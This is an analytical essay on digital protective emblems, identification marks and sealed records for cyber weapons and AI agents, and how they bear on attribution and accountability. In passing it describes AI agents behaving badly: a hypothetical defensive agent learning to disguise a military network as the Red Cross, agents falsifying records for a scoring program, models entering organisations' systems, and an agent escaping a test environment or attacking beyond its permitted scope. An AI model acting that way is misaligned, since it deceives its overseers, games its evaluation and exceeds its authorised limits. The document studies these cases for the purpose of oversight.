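Standards for digital emblems are moving slowly. The IETF working group planned to finish its list of requirements around November 2025, then agree on an architecture, then write a protocol. It was still revising the requirements in July 2026, according to its document list, IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)*. The group had not adopted the ADEM specification or the architecture proposals, which were drafts by individuals. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has scheduled its own technical report for January 2028, according to ITU's *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems*.

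States must then decide how to put the emblem into law. They could amend the technical annex of the 1977 protocol, which already defines a flashing blue light for medical aircraft, or negotiate a new protocol, which would take longer. In October 2024, the states party to the Geneva Conventions adopted a resolution that encouraged the ICRC to keep consulting on the emblem but created no duty to recognise it. The law already protects hospitals and their data, even without the emblem.

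### Why the incentives differ

A working emblem helps both a hospital, which usually wants attackers to see it, and a law-abiding attacker, who wants to avoid hitting a hospital by mistake. Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues (2026) reason in *Digital Emblems* that attackers will pay attention to an emblem only if they are confident that targets cannot fake protection and that checking for the emblem will not reveal the attackers. The designers' main task is therefore to stop systems not entitled to protection from carrying the emblem.

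A hospital's emblem is meant to protect its bearer, but a mark naming the owner of a cyber weapon would expose the owner to retaliation, prosecution and the loss of a secret operation, while most of the benefit would go to the victims. The owner would therefore have good reason to omit the mark, erase it or insert another country's. A cyber weapon without a required mark would break the rules, whereas a hospital without an emblem has done nothing wrong and may have removed it for safety. But no one could tell from the missing mark whose rules to enforce, or against whom.

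Soldiers accept a mark that makes them easier to shoot partly because it gives them prisoner-of-war status if they are captured. Arms manufacturers accept serial numbers because they help with stock control and police work, and because manufacturers rarely commit the crimes themselves. Neither reason applies easily to cyber weapons. Prisoner-of-war status does not apply to programs, and the agency that writes a program often also releases it, so a mark would help identify the people responsible for the attack.

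### Could an AI agent learn to pose as the Red Cross?

An agent could misuse a protective sign even if its operators would never order it to. Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law, and Adriaan Wiese, who works in defence technology, argue this in the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), but they report no actual case.

They imagine an agent that defends a military network, learns by trial and error, and is rewarded for reducing successful attacks. Such agents can often create decoys and disguise computers. The agent might find in old records that attackers hit Red Cross systems less often, or read online that the Red Cross is protected. It could then make the network look like the Red Cross's so that law-abiding enemies would leave it alone.

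This is plausible, but it depends on how the agent learns. If the simulated attacks it faces in training never spare the Red Cross, the disguise will earn no reward, so the agent will have no reason to adopt it. An agent built on a language model could instead get the idea from its training text. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a similar incentive to deceive and falsified some of their records for a scoring program.

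Kwik and Wiese think it makes no legal difference that the operators did not foresee the disguise. Perfidy requires intent, but the ban on misusing the emblem is absolute and applies whether the disguise fools a person or another AI. Their reading is strong for the red cross but weaker for the flag of truce and the emblem for cultural property, because the 1977 protocol forbids misuse of those two only when it is deliberate.

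They suggest training the agent not to imitate particular domains, signs and addresses. Developers could also enforce a list of these outside the learning part of the software, so the agent cannot unlearn it. But the list has to cover more than the red cross emblem, since an agent forbidden to copy that might copy a hospital's login page.

The two also expect authenticated emblems to help, because an agent is extremely unlikely to forge a certificate. They are probably right about forgery, but an agent that defended both a hospital's network and a military one might have access to a genuine key. The operators should keep that key where the agent cannot use it.

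## How could a cyber weapon carry an identification mark?

The cryptography behind the Red Cross's digital emblem could also identify an attacker. Neil Rowe, a computer scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, suggested this in *War Crimes from Cyberweapons* (2007), long before work on the emblem began. He proposed that states sign their attack code and that a neutral body keep the signatures on file.

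### From Rowe's signatures to Guarino's treaty

Rowe started from the ban on perfidy. Nothing in a stream of bits identifies an attacker as a uniform identifies a soldier, and attackers usually work through computers in neutral countries, so a victim may retaliate against a country that someone else has framed. He therefore wanted attackers to identify themselves, a practice he called self-attribution. He compared a signature to the chemicals in plastic explosives, although those do not identify the maker. He concluded that states should prohibit cyber weapons much like biological weapons, and he proposed marks as one way to limit the harm if states used cyber weapons anyway.

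Rowe (2009), in *The Ethics of Cyberweapons in Warfare*, suggested that the United Nations could hold the keys for checking cyberweapons' signatures. He added that signatures would also help attackers, who could recognise computers they had already attacked and leave them alone. Rowe (2010), in *Towards Reversible Cyberattacks*, looked for attacks that the attacker could undo, such as encrypting a victim's data and handing over the key after the war. He again recommended signatures, because the victim has to know whom to ask for the key. Lin, Allhoff and Rowe (2012), in *War 2.0*, proposed an international agreement that cyberattacks should carry the attacking organisation's signature, and saw "no particular technical obstacles". They are right about making a signature, but it is much harder to make one that remains useful after an enemy has handled the program.

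Guarino also suggested marks in 2013, for different reasons and without citing Rowe. He argued that if software can count as a state agent, there should be a way to tell a military agent from a civilian one. The marks in his suggested treaty might be "mandatory signatures or watermarks", but he did not describe how either would work. A watermark is information built into the program itself, which makes it harder to remove than a signature attached at the end.

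A state can also identify itself without marking the weapon. *Attribution, delayed attribution and covert cyber-attack* (McDade, 2014), a thesis by a US Navy lieutenant at Rowe's school, treats self-attribution as a public declaration of responsibility, which a government might make before an attack, straight after it or much later. McDade found that neither international law nor national policy required such a declaration. Rowe (2015), in *Distinctive Ethical Challenges of Cyberweapons*, preferred a signature because anyone can make a false declaration. He also wanted attackers, once the war was over, to give their victims a list of the sites and software they had attacked, much as armies record where they laid mines.

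### Four designs compared

These proposals and the plain label that some hackers already use suggest four designs. Only the sealed record stays outside the weapon.

| Design | Who can read it | Does it survive alteration? | Can someone copy it? | Does it reveal the weapon to a defender? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open label | Anyone | No. Anyone can delete or rewrite it | Yes, easily | Yes, if the defender knows what to look for |
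| Digital signature | Anyone with the public key | No, but the check shows that something has changed | Only along with the program it belongs to, unless someone steals the private key | Yes, if the defender has the public key |
| Hidden mark | Anyone with the reading key | Sometimes | Yes, along with the program. Moving it to another program is harder | Probably not, until the reading key leaks |
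| Sealed record | Whoever may open it | Yes, but an altered program may no longer match it | An impostor cannot backdate one | No, unless the keeper leaks it |

### An open label

An open label is a name, flag or logo that anyone can read, either in the program or on the victim's screen. According to War on the Rocks, the Syrian Electronic Army, a hacker group that supported the Assad government, put its logo on websites it had broken into. The group wanted the credit, so the label was probably accurate.

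An impostor can do the same. In April 2015, attackers took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and posed as a "Cyber Caliphate" that supported Islamic State. French investigators later suspected Russian hackers. A discreet label, such as a line of text inside the program file, is no harder to fake. A security company that had seen the label once could also search every customer's computer for it.

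### A digital signature

A signature depends on a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always produces the same hash, but changing a single letter produces a completely different one, and with a good method nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same hash. A military could sign a program in four steps:

1. It creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to a body such as the United Nations.
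2. It finishes the program and calculates the hash.
3. It uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature, and attaches the signature to the program.
4. After an attack, an investigator who has recovered the program calculates the hash again and uses the public key to check that the signature fits it.

If the check succeeds, someone with the private key signed exactly this program, but that person may not have worked for the state that owned the key. The makers of Stuxnet signed parts of it with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies, so Windows accepted those parts as the companies' own software. A state that regretted an attack could claim that someone had stolen its key.

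The check does not show who released the program either. An enemy who captures a signed weapon can send an unaltered copy against a third country, and the signature will still be valid. To guard against this, the military could sign a statement giving the program's hash, intended target and permitted dates. Investigators who found a copy in another country's bank a year later would see that it did not match the statement. But a defender who found the statement before the attack would learn the target, so the military would have to encrypt it or store it separately from the program.

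Alteration is a particular problem for autonomous agents, because an agent that writes new code changes its own program and invalidates the old signature. Engineers could sign only a core that never changes, but the signature would then authenticate only that core. They could also give the agent a private key to sign its own changes, but a defender who captured the agent might extract the key and sign anything with it. A signed core is the better choice, because a stolen key would make every later signature doubtful.

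Anyone who recovers the program can also delete the signature. Rowe suggested in 2010 that an attacker could prove it had cleaned up a system by showing that none of its signatures remained, but this search would miss any copy whose signature had been deleted.

Rowe acknowledged in 2009 that a signature might help defenders notice an attack, but he thought the risk was small because each file has a different signature and ordinary software is signed too. That reasoning holds only if defenders lack the public key. A defender who has the key to check signatures after an attack can also use it beforehand to test every signed program that arrives and block any signed by a foreign cyber command.

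### A hidden mark

A hidden mark avoids this problem because only someone with a reading key can find it. The technique, steganography, conceals information in data that looks innocent. In one of Rowe's examples from 2007, a program contains four commands that work equally well in any order. The choice among the 24 possible orders can stand for a number from 1 to 24. Hiding a common type of signature, which is 512 bits long, would take 112 such groups of four commands. That many groups might fit in a large program but not in a small one.

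Whoever holds the key for reading marks decides who learns whether a weapon carries one. A company that suffers an attack could not check for the mark and would have to ask a trusted body to do it. If the same secret key both wrote and read the marks, that body could also forge them. Two keys would be safer. The trusted body would hold a reading key that shows where to look, and it would find an ordinary digital signature there that only the attacking state could have made.

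It is hard to make a hidden mark both durable and difficult to fake. Engineers can repeat the mark throughout a program so that it survives if someone removes a part. But an enemy who knows the method can destroy the mark without finding it, by rearranging every group of interchangeable commands. Rowe wanted the mark to depend on the program's contents as well as on a secret key, because an analyst who had several weapons from one state might otherwise spot the pattern they share and plant it in another program. However, the more closely the mark depends on the contents, the more easily an innocent change to the program spoils it.

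A leaked reading key would expose every weapon marked with it, including those already placed in enemy networks. The military should therefore use a new reading key for each operation, although the trusted body would then have to try many keys before it could tell a victim that it had found no mark.

### A sealed record

The military can use a sealed record to commit itself before the attack while revealing nothing until later. Before releasing an agent, the staff write down the hash of its software, the permitted targets and dates, and the name of the officer who approved the mission. They add a long random number and calculate the hash of the whole record. They send only this last hash to a neutral keeper, which notes the time. Nobody can work out the record from its hash, and the random number prevents a spy from guessing the contents and checking the guess by hashing it.

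After the war, or whenever the rules require it, the military hands over the record. The keeper recalculates the record's hash, and a match with the earlier hash proves that the record existed before the attack and that nobody has changed it since.

Rowe's 2007 paper contains part of this design. He suggested that a neutral site could store signatures with the names of those responsible for them, or some of the signed attack code, but he did not say that states should lodge this material before an attack. A state that writes its record afterwards can adjust the permitted targets to fit whatever the agent hit.

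A state could still cheat by lodging ten records that name ten different targets and opening only the most convenient one. The keeper should number the deposits and make the state open all of them eventually. A state could also refuse to open a record at all. To prevent that, it could lodge the full record in encrypted form and divide the key among several trustees, any three of whom could open it together. But spies would then have a strong reason to go after the trustees, and few militaries would accept that risk to their current target lists.

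A sealed record can also give more detail than forensic evidence. According to Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, technical attribution normally identifies a group of attackers or a campaign rather than a place the police could raid. A record could name the unit and the officer. But it has to match the program that investigators recover, and an agent that has rewritten itself may not match. Staff could lodge separate hashes for many parts of the software so that the unchanged parts still match, but they can't hash code the agent hasn't written yet.

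### How much should a mark change investigators' minds?

Investigators usually have some evidence of who was behind a cyber incident. Herbert Lin writes in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* that attribution draws on technical traces, human sources, intercepted communications, history and geopolitics, and that every judgement is somewhat uncertain.

Suppose that, on this evidence, there is a 60% chance that state A is responsible for an attack. Investigators then find A's mark in the program, and they know that it appears in 90% of A's operations. How much the mark should change their estimate depends on how often it would appear if someone else were responsible.

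In a hypothetical set of 1,000 attacks like this one, State A carried out 600, and 540 of those carry its mark. Impostors carried out the other 400.

| How often impostors reproduce the mark | Marked attacks by A | Marked attacks by impostors | Chance that A did it, if the mark is present | Chance that A did it, if the mark is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 540 | 360 | 60% | 60% |
| 30% | 540 | 120 | 82% | 18% |
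| 1% | 540 | 4 | 99% | 13% |

If impostors reproduce the mark as often as A uses it, finding it does not help investigators identify the attacker, and the chance that A was responsible stays at 60%. If impostors reproduce it in 30% of their attacks, a marked attack is three times as likely under A as under an impostor, which raises the chance to about 82%. If they reproduce it in only 1%, a marked attack is 90 times as likely under A, and the chance rises to about 99%.

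The example assumes that every other culprit tries to pose as A. If only one in ten tried, and 30% of those succeeded, the mark would appear in 3% of the attacks by others, and finding it would raise the chance that A was responsible to about 98%. The mark must also be new evidence. If investigators had already used it to reach the 60% estimate, they would be counting it twice.

A missing mark can help to clear a state only if others have reason to believe that the state always uses one. The last column shows that when a mark is hard to copy, its absence lowers the chance that A was responsible from 60% to 13%, which might tempt a state to leave the mark off. But this figure assumes that A marks the attacks it wants to deny as faithfully as its others. If A marked only 10% of the attacks it wanted to deny, 540 of its 600 attacks of that kind would be unmarked, along with 396 of the impostors'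 400, and the chance that A was responsible would still be about 58%.

Nobody has published real rates for any of these designs. An open label probably belongs near the top row of the table, since copying it takes no skill. A signature that covers the target and dates may belong near the bottom row as long as the private key is safe.

### Olympic Destroyer

Investigators can also misjudge how easy a clue is to copy. On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, a destructive program disabled the organisers' computers, taking down the official website and the stadium's Wi-Fi. Security companies named the program Olympic Destroyer and soon found resemblances to earlier North Korean, Chinese and Russian operations.

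The most striking clue pointed to North Korea. Microsoft's programming tools automatically add a record of their versions to each program they build. Few people knew about this record, which works like an accidental identification mark. The record in one sample of Olympic Destroyer exactly matched the one in a program by Lazarus, a hacker group that many analysts link to the North Korean government.

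Researchers at Kaspersky then compared the record with the rest of the program. The record listed an old version of Microsoft's tools, but the code had features of a much newer one. Someone had copied the record from the Lazarus program to create a false flag, evidence planted to make investigators blame someone else.

The researchers had exposed one deception but had not identified the attacker. Other researchers traced related emails and servers to earlier Russian operations. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over attacks including Olympic Destroyer and NotPetya. Russia denied involvement, and no court has tried the case.

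An analyst who believed that impostors could reproduce the record only 1% of the time would have gone from 60% to 99% confident that North Korea was guilty. If a capable impostor could copy it 90% of the time, the analyst should have stayed at 60%. The error would have come from the wrong belief about copying, not from the forensic work.

A digital signature would have made this deception harder. The copied record was not tied to the code around it, so it took an expert to notice the mismatch. If Lazarus had signed its programs, a signature copied from one of them would have failed the check on Olympic Destroyer. But a secret hacker group does not want to sign its work, and the attackers could have planted other clues, such as reused code or foreign words, which signatures do not protect.

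### Identifiers for AI agents

Interest in marks has revived because companies now send AI agents onto the internet to shop, book and do research, and websites want to know whose agents they are dealing with. Under Web Bot Auth, a method the internet company Cloudflare promoted in 2025, the operator publishes a public key and its agent signs each request to a website. The same year, Tobin South and colleagues proposed in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that an agent also carry proof of who gave it a task and the limits that person set. A military agent's sealed record would contain much the same information.

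*Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, by Kraprayoon, Staes-Polet and colleagues, applies the idea to critical infrastructure such as power and water. It proposes attaching lasting credentials to the traffic an agent sends, which anyone could verify cryptographically. When an agent contacts a power company, the credential would leave a trace that helps the company detect attacks.

This should work well if the operator cooperates. A power company could admit a contractor's maintenance agent, notice that it was trying to open the wrong breaker, cancel its credential and call the contractor within minutes. A call like that would have helped in 2026, when Anthropic learned from old transcripts that its models had entered three organisations' systems.

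An agent may misbehave even if its operator means well. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified records, and an agent that controls its own credential might remove it or use another agent's. Operators should therefore attach the credential at a gateway outside the agent's control. This fails if the agent reaches the internet without going through the gateway, as an agent that escapes from a test environment may do.

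An identifier can be used to identify an attacker only if the attacker agrees to carry it or makes a mistake. Hostile operators can leave the identifier off, steal a credential, rent an agent from a careless company, or make their agent look like a person using a web browser.

Identifiers can make hostile agents easier to find even if only honest agents carry them, because fewer agents are left unidentified. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 agents contact a water company in a month, and that ten of them are hostile and have no identifier. If half of the honest agents carry one, about 5,000 unidentified agents remain, and only one in 500 is hostile. If 99.9% of the honest agents carry one, about 20 remain, and half are hostile. Identifiers would therefore help little until nearly every honest operator had adopted them. The operator of a closed industrial network can reach that point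 by refusing all agents without a credential, but a public website that did so would turn away too many legitimate visitors.

Besides identifiers, Kraprayoon and colleagues recommend decoy systems that attract hostile agents, AI tools that sort security alerts, a standard format in which AI companies can report threats, and an exchange where AI and cloud companies would look for attacks at their source. The decoys and the exchange are more promising than identifiers against a foreign cyber command, because neither needs the attacker's consent. The exchange would, however, miss an agent that a military ran on its own computers with its own model.

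For a military, the most practical use of such credentials may be among its own forces and allies. If an agent could recognise an allied agent, or a website run by an allied intelligence service, it could avoid attacking them by mistake. Only friendly systems would need to be able to read the mark, and a hidden mark or an encrypted credential could make this possible. The owner of a computer that the agent damaged would still be unable to read it.

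## Would marks make planners and commanders more accountable?

A mark that outsiders can read could help the owner of a damaged computer find out who was responsible. But accountability also requires the people or states responsible to explain their decision and bear its consequences, and a mark cannot make them do either.

### Inside a military and outside it

Suppose a commander sends an agent to cut the power to an air base, and it cuts off a hospital too. Military investigators would need to know who approved the target, who set the limits on what the agent could do, and who ordered its release. These may be different officers, and perhaps only one of them made a mistake. If the order allowed the agent to open only the base's breaker, but an engineer loaded an older version of the software that lacked that limit, the officer who approved the target may have done nothing wrong.

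Signed orders and operation logs can settle most of this without a mark. If the order includes the hash of the approved software, investigators can also check whether the program they recover is the version the officers approved. The military can keep that hash in its own files and leave the weapon unmarked. But someone with access to the files might later remove a name or widen the list of permitted targets. A sealed record would expose the change, because an outside keeper would have received the record's hash before the attack.

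The hospital cannot read the orders or the logs, and may not even know which country sent the agent.

| Who wants an explanation | Their main question | What orders and logs offer | What a mark could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superiors and military courts | Which officer made the mistake? | Most of the answer, if the files are honest and complete | Proof that nobody changed the order or the software |
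| Victims | Who did this? | Nothing while the files are secret | The state, and the officers if a record names them |
| Legislators | Did the military stay within its authority? | Whatever the government shows them | A check on what the government shows them |
| Other states | Which state is responsible? | Nothing while the files are secret | Evidence against one state, or in favour of another |

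A state can satisfy one of these groups and ignore the rest. It might punish an officer in secret while publicly denying the attack, or compensate the hospital without naming an officer.

### What marks could improve

A sealed record could make it easier to trace who approved an operation, which is hard when many people contribute to the decision. *Overcoming the Cyber Weapons Paradox* (Goines, 2017) describes the American process as far as unclassified documents allow. Planners in the Department of Defense prepare an offensive cyber operation, and someone at "national level", probably in the White House, approves it. Goines, a US Air Force lawyer, doubts that this person could know about every software weakness that other agencies are exploiting. The person who gives final approval may therefore know little about the operation's details, so a useful record would also name the people who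 chose the target and set the limits.

Marks could also help establish state responsibility. International law holds a state responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders, but someone must first show whose forces they were. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, notes that some lawyers would require only that a state's involvement be more likely than not. If other evidence gives a 60% chance that state A was responsible, it meets that standard without a mark. A hard-to-copy mark that raises the chance to 99% would matter more to a government that wants to be surer before it retaliates.

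A criminal court must be sure beyond reasonable doubt before it convicts a person, and lawyers who put a number on this standard usually choose 90 to 95%. Suppose investigators are 99% sure that state A's forces carried out an attack and, if they did, 70% sure that a particular colonel approved it. The investigators are then about 69% sure that the colonel approved the attack. A mark that identifies the state would not raise the 70%, but a record that names the colonel could.

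Courts are often less strict than these numbers suggest. Jain cites research in which juries frequently convicted when they thought guilt was 50 to 75% likely, and a review of international trials which found that judges relied heavily on the organisation a defendant belonged to. A mark that names only a unit could encourage judges to do the same, and so harm someone who served in the unit but had no part in the attack.

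Planners might take more care if they expected outsiders to read the order one day. An officer would have a stronger reason to ask whether a hospital depends on the controller. This effect is plausible but hard to measure. Requiring signatures can make people more or less cautious. Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum requires officials to sign an explanation when they reject a weapon, which probably encourages them to approve it. Officers might also protect themselves by writing vague records. If the permitted targets were "all military systems in the country", an attack on almost any military computer there would comply with the order.

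### The "loud" weapons of 2016

A state may also want its enemy to know who attacked. On 30 August 2016, Shawn Turskey, the executive director of US Cyber Command, told a government conference that the command wanted "loud" tools that investigators could definitively trace to the US military, according to CyberScoop's *U.S. Cyber Command director*. He said intelligence agencies never want to be caught, but in other operations "you actually want the adversary to know". The command would also need tools and infrastructure entirely separate from those of the intelligence agencies.

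A Cyber Command official told C4ISRNET's *CYBERCOM wants adversary to know it's hacked* (2016) that commanders might want to send a message by revealing their aims. The official said the effort was broad and not tied to one operation, such as the campaign against Islamic State. Turskey later called traceable tools a means of deterrence, according to CyberScoop's *U.S. Cyber Command’s weapons will be created by contractors, senior official says*. The reports are good evidence that the command wanted such tools in 2016, but they do not show that it built any.

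According to Goines, loud weapons might deter an enemy by showing which systems the United States will defend, demonstrating abilities the enemy had only suspected, and making later threats more believable. They could also provoke retaliation, a possibility he leaves aside.

None of this necessarily requires a mark in the weapon. Lin (2016), in *Developing "Loud" Cyber Weapons*, asked why the United States should not just call the other country's embassy and describe the attack in detail. Days later, Lin (2016), in *Loud Cyber Weapons*, distinguished a weapon that anyone can recognise, like a missile with a flag painted on it, from an attack that the attacker can later prove it carried out. The proof could be details that only the attacker would know. He left open when a state would need a weapon that identifies itself.

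A state that wants credit for an attack can claim it with a phone call, but that doesn't help the victim of an attack the state regrets and would rather not acknowledge. A mark or a sealed record could make it harder to stay silent, because the state would have to commit to being identifiable before it knew how the attack would turn out. Signalling therefore gives a military a strong reason to want traceable weapons, but there is little reason to expect it to increase accountability as long as the military can choose which attacks to acknowledge.

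### Objections and replies

States value deniability because it lets them attack with less risk of retaliation, and some use outsiders to get it. *The Lawful Losers?* (Eisenmann, 2025) describes how Russia has benefited from criminal networks and informal hacking groups such as KillNet and XakNet. If a treaty required marks on military cyber weapons, a state might leave more of its attacks to such groups.

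A sealed record answers part of this objection, because a state can keep an operation secret for months or years and loses only the ability to deny it forever. A government that wants permanent deniability would refuse to join, or join and cheat, so marks would mostly bind states that were already willing to answer for their operations.

A mark might also alert the defender to the weapon. To reduce that risk, Lin suggested an encrypted insignia, different in each weapon, with a key that the United States would hand over when it chose to claim responsibility. A sealed record avoids the problem more completely, but the victim can learn nothing from the program itself and has to wait for the state or the record's keeper to disclose it.

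Opening a record can still reveal how a weapon works. Goines points out that once a victim knows how an attack worked, the same method may become useless, even if an intelligence agency is relying on it elsewhere. He would have government agencies decide together which weapons to use openly. The military could also lodge the method separately from the names, targets and dates, and keep it sealed for longer. Investigators would then learn who approved the attack before they learned how it worked, but they would need another way to check the link between the record and the recovered program.

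Others may reuse marked code to frame its first owner, though a signed statement of the target and dates or a sealed record makes this harder. The danger grows if a defensive agent automatically strikes back at whoever's mark it finds, because this would give an impostor an easy way to start a conflict. Ashley Deeks (2020) warns in *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?* that if a law allows autonomous responses only against certain named states, other states may stage attacks that appear to come from those states. A mark should be evidence for people to weigh and should never trigger a response by itself.

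The hardest objection to answer is that known culprits often face little punishment, as happened after NotPetya. Identifying them still makes punishment possible and may matter years later, for example if a government falls or an officer travels abroad, but this only partly answers the objection.

### What happened after NotPetya

NotPetya, which struck on 27 June 2017, had no known identification mark and was disguised as the work of criminals. Nearly eight months later, on 15 February 2018, the British government blamed the Russian military. The White House did the same and promised "international consequences". The Australian government added its condemnation in *Australia attributes NotPetya malware to Russia*, published by its Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade.

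According to the UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*, the National Cyber Security Centre assessed that the Russian military was "almost certainly responsible" for NotPetya, and the British government relied on that assessment and the broader context to conclude that the Kremlin was responsible. Russia's embassy in London replied that the accusation was "not backed by any evidence", according to TASS's *Russian embassy calls UK Foreign Office's accusations an attempt to demonize Russia* (2018). A reliable mark could have strengthened the link between the program and the military, but it would not have shown who in Moscow approved the attack.

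In March 2018 the United States sanctioned five entities and 19 individuals, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Cyber Actors for Interference with the 2016 U.S. Elections*. Axios' *Treasury Dept. sanctions Russian cyberactors for election meddling* (2018) reported that they included Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, which the Treasury called "directly responsible" for NotPetya. The sanctions also covered other conduct, such as election interference. Dark Reading's *Trump Administration Slaps Sanctions on Russian Hackers, Operatives* called the sanctions "mostly symbolic".

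The European Union followed in July 2020 with its first sanctions for cyberattacks, imposing travel bans and asset freezes (EEAS, *EU imposes the first ever sanctions against cyber-attacks*). The Moscow Times (2020) reported that the list included the GRU unit accused of carrying out NotPetya. The list also named four GRU agents for a different operation, an attempt to penetrate the international chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague.

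American prosecutors went further in October 2020, when they charged six GRU officers. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Pennsylvania's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020), four of the six developed components of NotPetya. In the summary of the charges, none of the six is accused of approving its release. Investigators had named individual programmers without the help of a mark, but they had not publicly identified the commander who approved the attack.

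The accusations did not stop the GRU. According to the UK Foreign Office's *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks*, British officials judged that the GRU almost certainly tried to break into the Foreign Office's computers in March 2018, a month after the British statement. American prosecutors allege that the charged officers and their accomplices continued their campaign until at least October 2019. The sanctions and accusations may still have prevented other attacks.

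If Russia had lodged an honest sealed record before releasing NotPetya, and a keeper had opened it within days, victims would have learned who was responsible months earlier. The Russian embassy could hardly have claimed that there was no evidence. The record might have included the name of the officer who approved the release, and it would have shown whether the planners meant to damage computers outside Ukraine. That would matter to Heritage Valley, an American health provider with two hospitals, which lost systems for cardiology, surgery and other critical work for about a week.

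But a government that disguised an attack as crime would not have filed an honest record. Even if it had, the officers would still have been in Russia, whose constitution forbids extraditing citizens. Marks would be more useful after a mistake, when a state wants to admit what happened and prove that it had aimed at something else.

### The responsibility gap

Investigators may know who released an autonomous weapon and still disagree about whether that person is to blame. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in his 2007 paper "Killer Robots" that perhaps nobody would be to blame. He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned that it could choose the wrong target, and they could not predict everything it would learn. The commander sent it but did not choose those soldiers as the target. Punishing the machine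 would make no sense because it cannot suffer.

Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own choices but are not fully responsible for them. He argued that a just war requires someone to be answerable for deaths, and concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

Jain notes that a war crime normally requires a guilty mind as well as a forbidden act. If an algorithm performs the act in a way that no one intended, there may be no one with a guilty mind. Jain therefore distinguishes responsibility (whether someone is bound by a rule and liable for breaking it) from accountability (the procedures for enforcing the rule). Marks can improve those procedures, but they cannot make someone guilty who lacked the required state of mind.

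One reply relies on command responsibility. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, commanders can be guilty if they knew or should have known that forces under their effective control were committing crimes, and did not take reasonable steps to stop or punish them. This rule fits an agent badly because it assumes that a subordinate committed a crime, and software cannot commit one. It works better for the people who use the agent. A general who knew that the staff kept releasing agents without checking for hospitals could be responsible for failing to stop any crimes the staff committed.

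It is simpler to treat the agent as a weapon and judge the commander's decision to release it. Suppose tests in realistic conditions showed that an agent attacked outside its permitted scope in 29% of runs, about the rate AISI found for Astra in simulation. A commander who knew that figure and released the agent into a network shared with hospitals could hardly claim to be surprised by such an attack. If the rate was one in 25,000 and the staff had taken every reasonable precaution, it would be much harder to call the commander guilty. Sparrow's argument is therefore strongest for rare failures that careful people did not foresee, and much weaker when a commander accepts a serious known risk.

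However, taking a serious risk is not always a crime. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, so it may not be able to convict a commander who was only reckless. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia was more willing to convict for reckless attacks on civilians. A military can set a lower threshold for its own discipline and dismiss an officer for carelessness that no international court would punish.

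When no individual is guilty, Jain prefers to enforce the law of war against the party that fought. A state can be responsible without a guilty officer, and it has the money to compensate victims. This seems the best reply to Sparrow as far as victims are concerned, though it does not fully meet his demand that a person be answerable for a death. But the law requires only feasible precautions. If a state took all of them and a hospital still lost power, it may not have broken the law, and governments would have to agree separately to compensate the victims.

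### What a mark cannot settle

A mark can help to show which agent caused the damage, but not whether the commander could have foreseen it. Suppose the order limited an agent to fourteen computers at an airfield, but it attacked an electricity company. A sealed record would prove that the company was not a permitted target. That would not make anyone responsible, because the commander could use the record to argue that the agent disobeyed a lawful order.

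Investigators would need to know what the commander knew at the time. A fuller record could include the test results, the estimate of harm to civilians, the known failures of earlier versions and any objections from the staff. This would make it harder for a commander to claim ignorance of a warning, or for a critic to claim that the danger had been obvious. But the officers would write the record themselves, and if they wrote that they expected no civilian harm, a court would still have to decide whether they had good reason to believe that.

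A mark also cannot establish whether the expected harm was excessive, because that depends on the military advantage and on a judgement that reasonable commanders may make differently. It cannot show whether an agent misunderstood a clear order or correctly followed a badly written one either, although the text of the order would help.

### What legislatures can check

Voters can hold planners and commanders to account only through their representatives. According to Deeks, a legislature that oversees the use of force needs reliable information, enough knowledge to understand it, and time to decide. She argues that autonomous cyber tools make all three scarcer.

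Legislators often have little say before an attack. By 2020 the American executive branch claimed it needed advance approval from Congress only for something close to a full-scale war, and cyber operations put so few troops at risk that they would almost never meet that threshold. Germany's parliament has to approve non-defensive deployments of troops in advance, but the government may act alone when danger is imminent. According to Eisenmann, Germany's strict oversight slows operations, while weaker oversight in the United States and Britain can reduce public trust.

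American law did give Congress a role after some cyber operations. As Deeks described it in 2020, the military had to report an operation to the defence committees within 48 hours if it was meant to have effects outside existing hostilities and carried at least a medium chance of retaliation, detection or collateral effects. Two autonomous systems might exchange thousands of attacks in that time.

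Congress also struggled for months to see the classified policy on who may approve offensive cyber operations. Some legislatures have far fewer resources than Congress; Hungary's defence committee had a budget of €4,000 in 2004. Even insiders can misunderstand complex systems. In 2013 the US director of national intelligence said that a surveillance programme had broken court rules partly because different parts of the National Security Agency understood it differently. After a cyber conflict, legislators would also have less independent evidence than after a conventional war, because journalists cannot visit the battlefield and talk to the troops.

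A sealed record would let a committee compare the military's report with what the officers wrote before the attack, and notice if the permitted targets had changed. It would not show how the agent worked or give the committee time to prevent the attack.

Deeks therefore wants legislatures to act earlier. They could set in law where the military may use autonomous cyber tools, against which adversaries and with what foreseeable effects, and require limits that stop an exchange from escalating. They could also ask where the military has already gained access to foreign networks to prepare for later attacks. The long preparation that autonomous tools require may also help civilian oversight inside the government. Diplomats and justice ministry lawyers could help write an agent's rules months before its release, but they would have no chance to intervene once it was running.

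Her proposals include a commission of independent experts with security clearances, who would review the government's conduct and report to the legislature and, in unclassified form, to the public. Such a commission could also keep the sealed records. A foreign hospital would trust it less than it would trust a neutral international body, but a military would be more willing to give the commission the names of officers and targets.
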